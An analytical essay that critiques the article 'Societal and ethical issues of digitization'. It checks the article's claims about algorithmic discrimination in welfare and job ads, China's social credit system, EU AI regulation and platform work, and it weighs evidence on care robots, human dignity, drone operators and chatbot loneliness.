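In the reporters' account, published by the Pulitzer Center, Paul de Koning, who worked on Smart Check for the city, saw it as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart thought that no technical adjustment could remove the risk to claimants' rights. The pilot does not settle their dispute, since one failed model cannot show that every model would fail. But it does show the value of testing in public and being willing to stop, because a city that skipped the pilot would have put a biased system into regular use. Claimants may still side with de Zwart. In research described by the Max Planck Society, offering a right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in such systems.

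### Google's job advertisements

The article reports an experiment in which Google showed advertisements for senior posts to female jobseekers less often than to men with a similar profile. This experiment is its main evidence that automated systems discriminate.

For *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) wrote software that simulated 1,000 users, each with its own browser. On the page where Google lets people adjust their advertising profile, the software set the gender to female for a randomly chosen half and to male for the rest. All the simulated users visited the same 100 employment websites and then collected the advertisements on the *Times of India* site. Because only the randomly assigned gender setting differed, any consistent difference in the advertisements had to come from that setting.

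The largest difference was in two advertisements from a career coaching service for executive jobs paying more than $200,000. The simulated men received them 1,852 times and the simulated women 318 times. The advertisements promoted coaching rather than vacancies, so the phrase "advertisements for senior posts" is slightly wrong.

The article also doesn't mention that this was one of five gender experiments and that the other four were inconclusive. When Datta and colleagues repeated the experiment two months later, the two advertisements had almost disappeared. They appeared 48 times, always for men, which was too few for a statistically significant result. The original finding remains statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so it was very unlikely to be chance, but it concerns one advertiser in one month.

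The researchers could not tell who or what caused the difference, because they saw only what went into Google's system and what came out. The coaching service might have asked for a male audience, which Google's policies allowed, or Google's software might have learned that men clicked on such advertisements more often. If the advertiser chose men, a person discriminated and the software only carried out the instruction, which makes this a weak example of discrimination by an automated system.

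Better evidence came in 2025. The campaign group Global Witness placed job advertisements on Facebook without asking for men or women, so the advertiser's choice cannot explain who saw them. Facebook showed the advertisements for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women, as the Texas television station KVIA reported. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes and that Meta, Facebook's owner, should have monitored and corrected it, according to *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025). Meta lost because it failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. This avoids the difficulty that Datta and colleagues faced, because outsiders only have to demonstrate a suspicious pattern, and the company, which can inspect its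 own system, has to explain it. However, the institute's rulings are not legally binding.

### China's citizen score

In its discussion of balance of power, the article states that the Chinese government keeps a score for each citizen, which helps determine whether that person can get a loan, a visa or a job. The article gives no source for this. The nearest reference is in the preceding sentence, which cites a 2015 manifesto by Dirk Helbing and others for its description of a future scenario.

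The claim is wrong. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School and Vincent Brussee, then at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, have studied the policy documents and found no national score for individuals. China's social credit system is a loose collection of blacklists, business regulations and local trials, much of it aimed at companies. Some of it is harsh. People who ignore a court order to pay their debts can be barred from buying plane or high-speed train tickets. A few cities, such as Rongcheng, did give residents points. Sesame Credit, which many early Western reports mistook for the government's score, was a voluntary commercial product from an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba.

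Either the blacklists or SyRI would have been a sound example of state power over citizens. SyRI combined more kinds of personal data than most of the Chinese schemes and was operating in the authors' own country.

### New rules for benefits and platform work

The EU's AI Act bans social scoring by governments and companies. The ban covers systems that rate people on their behaviour or personal characteristics over time, if the rating leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission gives the example, close to the Dutch cases, of a welfare agency that estimates the likelihood of fraud from irrelevant facts such as a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media. The ban does not cover an agency that uses relevant financial data to look for fraud.

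The Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is entitled to essential benefits, or to reduce, stop or reclaim those benefits. Authorities must assess how such a system would affect fundamental rights before they use it, and anyone seriously affected by a resulting decision can demand an explanation. These duties would have addressed much of what the court criticised in SyRI. But the Act excludes software that follows only rules written by people. If SyRI really was a simple decision tree with points that officials assigned by hand, a similar system today might fall outside the Act, even though claimants would find it just as hard to challenge.

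In the case of Uber drivers, the courts acted before legislators did. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the judges thought the review was little more than a formality and applied the data protection rules on automated decisions.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states had to turn into national law by 2 December 2026, goes further. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor or assess them and what those systems take into account, including customer ratings. Only a person may decide to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. Member states must also legally presume that someone is an employee when the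 facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, though the platform may try to prove otherwise. The directive neither sets a minimum rating nor forbids Uber to have one, so a driver with 4.5 stars can still lose the account.

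## Care robots and human dignity

"Societal and ethical issues of digitization" offers no theory of dignity. Instead, it describes a harm, dehumanization, which means treating a person as an object or a means, and groups several other problems with it. Without a theory of dignity, the article gives readers no way to tell a loss of dignity from an injustice, and an Uber driver who has to stay cheerful to keep an income could be an example of either.

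### Whether the cases share one idea

Some of the cases in the section on dignity fit that description well. A patient may feel like a parcel when a robot lifts them, a drone operator may see the enemy as a figure in a video game, and a licensing office may treat a driver as a record in a database. Other cases involve losing an ability. Drivers who obey a warning sound may stop thinking about why speed limits exist, and people who spend their time with virtual companions may forget how to settle an argument.

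Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means covers the first group. It also covers moral skill, though less directly, because Kant based dignity on the capacity for moral judgement. It doesn't cover virtual companions. A man who prefers a virtual girlfriend to a real one may be lonely, but his preference doesn't mean that anyone has used him as a means.

Unemployment is the issue that fits worst under the heading of human dignity. Royakkers and colleagues report the view that robots will bring growth and new jobs, and the opposing view that they will destroy jobs and prosperity. Both views are about wealth, and neither explains why losing a job would harm someone's dignity. The dignity row of the summary table omits unemployment, although the corresponding table in the 2017 report included it.

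Two sources on care robots cited in "Societal and ethical issues of digitization" contain a better candidate for a common idea of dignity, the capability approach. Developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, it judges a life by what a person is actually able to do and be. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities and holds that a life with dignity requires a sufficient level of each. They include forming one's own view of what is good, living with other people, and working "as a human being" in relationships of mutual recognition. That would explain why moral skill, virtual companions and even unemployment belong under dignity. But the list also includes bodily health, free expression and political participation, so dignity in this sense would cover most of the paper's other values, leaving fewer than six separate ones.

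### The argument against care robots

The article's main case runs roughly as follows:

1. Robots cannot feel empathy or return a patient's feelings.
2. Good care needs both, and therefore needs human contact.
3. If robots replace carers, the people they feed or lift may feel like objects.
4. Robots should therefore do only routine tasks, those that need no emotional or personal involvement.

The second step may be true of care as a whole without being true of every task. A patient may need a nurse who listens but not mind a machine raising the bed. The third step is a claim about how people feel, which researchers can test, and it doesn't follow from what robots lack. The fourth is hard to reconcile with the third. Lifting is among the most routine care tasks, yet "Societal and ethical issues of digitization" gives it as one of two examples of tasks that can make people feel like objects.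 Feeding is harder to classify, since a resident may have their longest conversation of the day during a meal.

"Societal and ethical issues of digitization" cites the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh in support of restricting care robots to routine tasks. But Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Health Care, Capabilities, and AI Assistive Technologies*, rejects any general case against care robots, even as replacements for human carers. He writes that machines "could take over routine tasks" so that carers have more time for patients. The article turns this reason for using robots for routine work into a limit on using them for anything else. It also puts "routine care tasks" in quotation marks, though the phrase doesn't appear in his paper.

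Coeckelbergh also disputes the second step, arguing that much human care lacks deep feeling too, because carers have too many patients and professionals are expected to keep some distance. Anyone who demands empathy and reciprocity from robots would therefore have to reject many existing care practices. He adds that being treated like a thing is arguably less degrading when a machine does it than when a human being does. He wants people to decide case by case, using Nussbaum's list to assess which capabilities a particular robot would restore or weaken.

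*Societal and ethical issues of digitization* cites Amanda Sharkey's *Robots and Human Dignity* (2014) on the risk of dehumanized care. Sharkey wants to prevent a future in which only robots look after older people, and she warns that a robot that moves people as if they were objects could humiliate them. But she uses the capability approach to assess the benefits of care robots as well as the risks. An exoskeleton that helps someone walk can let them visit friends and go to concerts again. A lifting robot can protect a carer's back. A robot pet can start conversations between residents, though staff may assume that it has met a resident's need for company.

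Amanda Sharkey begins with failures of human care, including a case in which a hidden camera recorded staff slapping a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She concludes that some robots, used sensitively, can help frail people do more. The article includes her warning but omits this conclusion. She also points out that the capability approach does little to address privacy or the felt experience of humiliation, which is the article's concern.

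### How people respond to care robots

Help from a human can also be humiliating. *WAFFLE* (2025), a paper on when a feeding robot should offer the next bite, cites research in which people fed by a carer felt anxious, self-conscious and like a burden. In *Does Humanness Matter?*, an interview study about the robot Pepper, one older woman said she would rather be bathed by a robot than by a succession of carers. Other participants could not imagine robots doing such work. A feeding robot that the user controls can let someone eat when they like again, unlike one that staff switch on and leave.

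Relatives and residents can disagree about what is undignified. *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health* describes a woman who enjoyed a group session with Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, while her son found it embarrassing and childish. Most residents in that research did not feel infantilised, although two women said the robots were meant for people needier than themselves.

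In *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned six Japanese group homes for people with dementia to have Paro, a robot seal, for an hour either once or three times a week. Staff put it on a table in the common room, invited residents to play with it and otherwise did not take part. After a month, care workers rated the severity of 12 symptoms, such as agitation and apathy, and how much each symptom burdened them.

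The researchers analysed 85 residents. In the homes with three sessions, the average burden score fell from 5.8 to 3.0 on a scale that runs to 60. In the homes with one session, it rose from 9.5 to 10.0. The estimated difference between these changes was 3.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.3). Symptoms also improved more with three sessions, by about 2 points, but that difference was not statistically significant.

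This is weak evidence that the seal helps. The trial had no group without a robot, the two groups had quite different scores at the start, and Covid-19 ended recruitment well short of the planned 147 participants. The care workers who filled in the questionnaire knew how often the seal came, and one of the researchers, Takanori Shibata, invented Paro. The trial also excluded residents who disliked Paro. Nobody measured whether residents felt respected, so the result is more relevant to the carers' side of the argument than to dignity.

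Evidence from Japanese nursing homes gives some support to Coeckelbergh's hope that machines would free up time for patients. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024), in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, surveyed homes in 2020 and 2022 and found that staff in homes with more robots shifted their effort towards "human touch" tasks. These homes also used fewer restraints and had fewer bed sores. However, homes with robots that help residents move about had more falls, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute. Homes that buy robots may be better run in other ways, so the robots may not have caused the improvements or the falls.

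Eggleston, Iizuka, Lee and Xi try to get around that problem in a study published in August 2026. Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* describes how they used 2017 data on about 860 homes to compare regions with different government subsidies for robots. They estimate that adopting robots raised total employment by about 26%, with the entire increase among staff on flexible, often part-time contracts. The method works only if the subsidies affected staffing solely through robots, but regions with generous subsidies may also have helped their nursing homes in other ways. Still, the finding is evidence against the fear that robots will put carers out of work, at least where homes cannot find enough staff. It does not show whether a part-time contract gives a carer the recognition that Nussbaum has in mind.

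### When using a robot becomes a duty

The 2017 report started its discussion of robots and dignity with a benefit that the article leaves out. Robots can do "dirty, dull & dangerous" work, some of it so bad that people should not have to do it if a machine can. Kool and colleagues took their strongest argument from the philosopher Bradley Strawser, who finds it morally repugnant to order a soldier into mortal danger when a robot could carry out the order. Under his "principle of unnecessary risk", an army has a duty to use the robot in such cases, for example to clear roadside bombs.

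Kool and colleagues extended the principle to traffic. Experts estimated that cars which automatically keep to the speed limit would cut road deaths in Europe by 20%, or about 5,200 a year based on the nearly 26,000 deaths in 2014. The EU has required speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024, but drivers can override it or switch it off. Kool and colleagues even asked whether sex robots should become an ethical obligation as an alternative to prostitution. The principle applies much less well here, because a robot protects people only if it replaces the abuse, and the police already have a duty to stop forced prostitution.

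Strawser's principle holds only when other things are equal. In care they may not be, because a nursing home resident may care a great deal who lifts them, and the risk to a nurse's back has to be weighed against what the resident loses. The principle is therefore less decisive in care than in war, where nobody loses out if a robot defuses a bomb, but it still gives carers a claim to protection. "Societal and ethical issues of digitization" leaves the principle out, which makes the case against robots look stronger than its authors had thought a year earlier.

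### Drone operators, biometrics and moral skill

Remote control keeps soldiers out of danger, but the article warns that it may also make killing feel like a game. In *The cubicle warrior* (2010), Royakkers and van Est argued that working through a screen conditions operators to dehumanize the enemy and detaches them morally from what they do. They concluded that it would then no longer be reasonable to hold the operators responsible.

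Royakkers and colleagues concede in a footnote that drone crews report exhaustion and strain in their private lives. In a 2014 survey of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, the psychologist Wayne Chappelle and colleagues found that 4.3% had symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. That is below the usual estimates for troops returning from deployment, but people who felt they were playing a game would rarely have such symptoms. Drone operators can watch the same person on camera for days and then see the body, which a bomber pilot seldom sees. The distress is evidence against the claim that screens numb operators in general, though some may still grow numb, and part of the strain may come from long shifts.

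*Societal and ethical issues of digitization* gives two examples of biometric errors. In the first, an American motorist lost his licence because face recognition software confused him with someone else, and he needed ten days to prove who he was. The article lists this as a "false negative", where a system fails to recognise the right person, but it was a false match. The second example fits better: about 2% of people have fingerprints that a scanner cannot read, because of old age or certain cancer treatments. In a country of 18 million, that would be 360,000 people. The designers had a standard user in mind, so everyone else needs a clerk with the authority to let them through. The motorist also needed a clerk who could overrule the system. An error violates a person's dignity mainly when nobody will listen to them.

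The philosopher Andreas Spahn objects that people who follow the prompts of persuasive technology are no longer making moral decisions. A driver may slow down at every warning and gradually lose any sense of why speeding is wrong. The critic Evgeny Morozov complains that such devices also narrow the questions people consider. A washing machine can encourage its owner to wash at a lower temperature, but it doesn't prompt them to ask whether the clothes need washing every day. "Societal and ethical issues of digitization" offers no evidence that drivers lose moral awareness in this way. Even if some do, the 2017 report described using speed assistance as a possible duty, and preventing thousands of deaths a year seems more important than keeping drivers in moral practice. Morozov's point is harder to dismiss, since people can use a device that makes driving cleaner without considering whether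 they should drive at all.

### Virtual company and loneliness

The article cites the psychologist Sherry Turkle, who fears that people who mostly have virtual contacts will forget how to cope with rejection and conflict. The article applies this concern to virtual reality and social media, and AI chatbots have since made it more pressing. In 2025, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI published a controlled experiment on the question. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or with one of two kinds of voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

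People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less with other people. This fits Turkle's fear, but the researchers assigned the type of conversation and not the amount of use, so heavy use may cause loneliness, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one is worse than using none.

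A Japanese trial of a different kind of machine, a small talking robot, had more hopeful results. In *Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Murayama and Takase (2025) recruited 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone, and tested the effect of four weeks with the robot. In a later analysis of 67 of them, *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, loneliness fell by 2.6 points on average while they had the robot, and by more among those who rarely saw anyone. Results varied widely, and some participants became lonelier. But human operators and relatives spoke to the participants through the robot, so it may have worked because it brought them human company.

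Coeckelbergh imagines a "Care Experience Machine" that gives people the complete experience of being cared for without any human taking part. He shares the common intuition that it would be wrong to plug patients into it, but admits that it is hard to say exactly why. His best answer is that care must restore real abilities, including the ability to live with others. By that standard, a chatbot provides good care if it helps a shy person talk to the neighbours, but not if it replaces them.

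### A right to meaningful human contact

Van Est, who co-wrote the article, had already suggested a new right to meaningful human contact as a remedy. He and Joost Gerritsen did so in *Human rights in the robot age* (2017), a Rathenau Instituut study for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. In April 2017 the Assembly recommended that older and disabled people should be able to choose contact with a person over a robot in their care, though its recommendations do not bind governments. The article, published the following year, doesn't mention the proposed right.

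No binding treaty or national law appears to have adopted the right for care. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI obliges states in general terms to respect human dignity but doesn't include this right. The EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. It also bans systems that exploit someone's age or disability to distort their behaviour in seriously harmful ways. New York and California now require companies that offer AI companions to tell users they are not talking to a human and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. These rules protect people from deception and some kinds of harm. But a nursing home that openly replaced most of its carers with robots could comply with all of them, so "hardly organized" remains a fair description on this point.

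A right to meaningful human contact would be difficult to write into law. The law would have to say how much contact is enough and who must provide it when homes cannot find staff. Amanda Sharkey suggests only that people may come to insist on care from real human beings "at least some of the time". The hardest part would be defining "meaningful". Sharkey also describes a man with dementia whom 106 different carers visited in the last year of his life. His wife complained that this violated his dignity, even though he had plenty of human contact.
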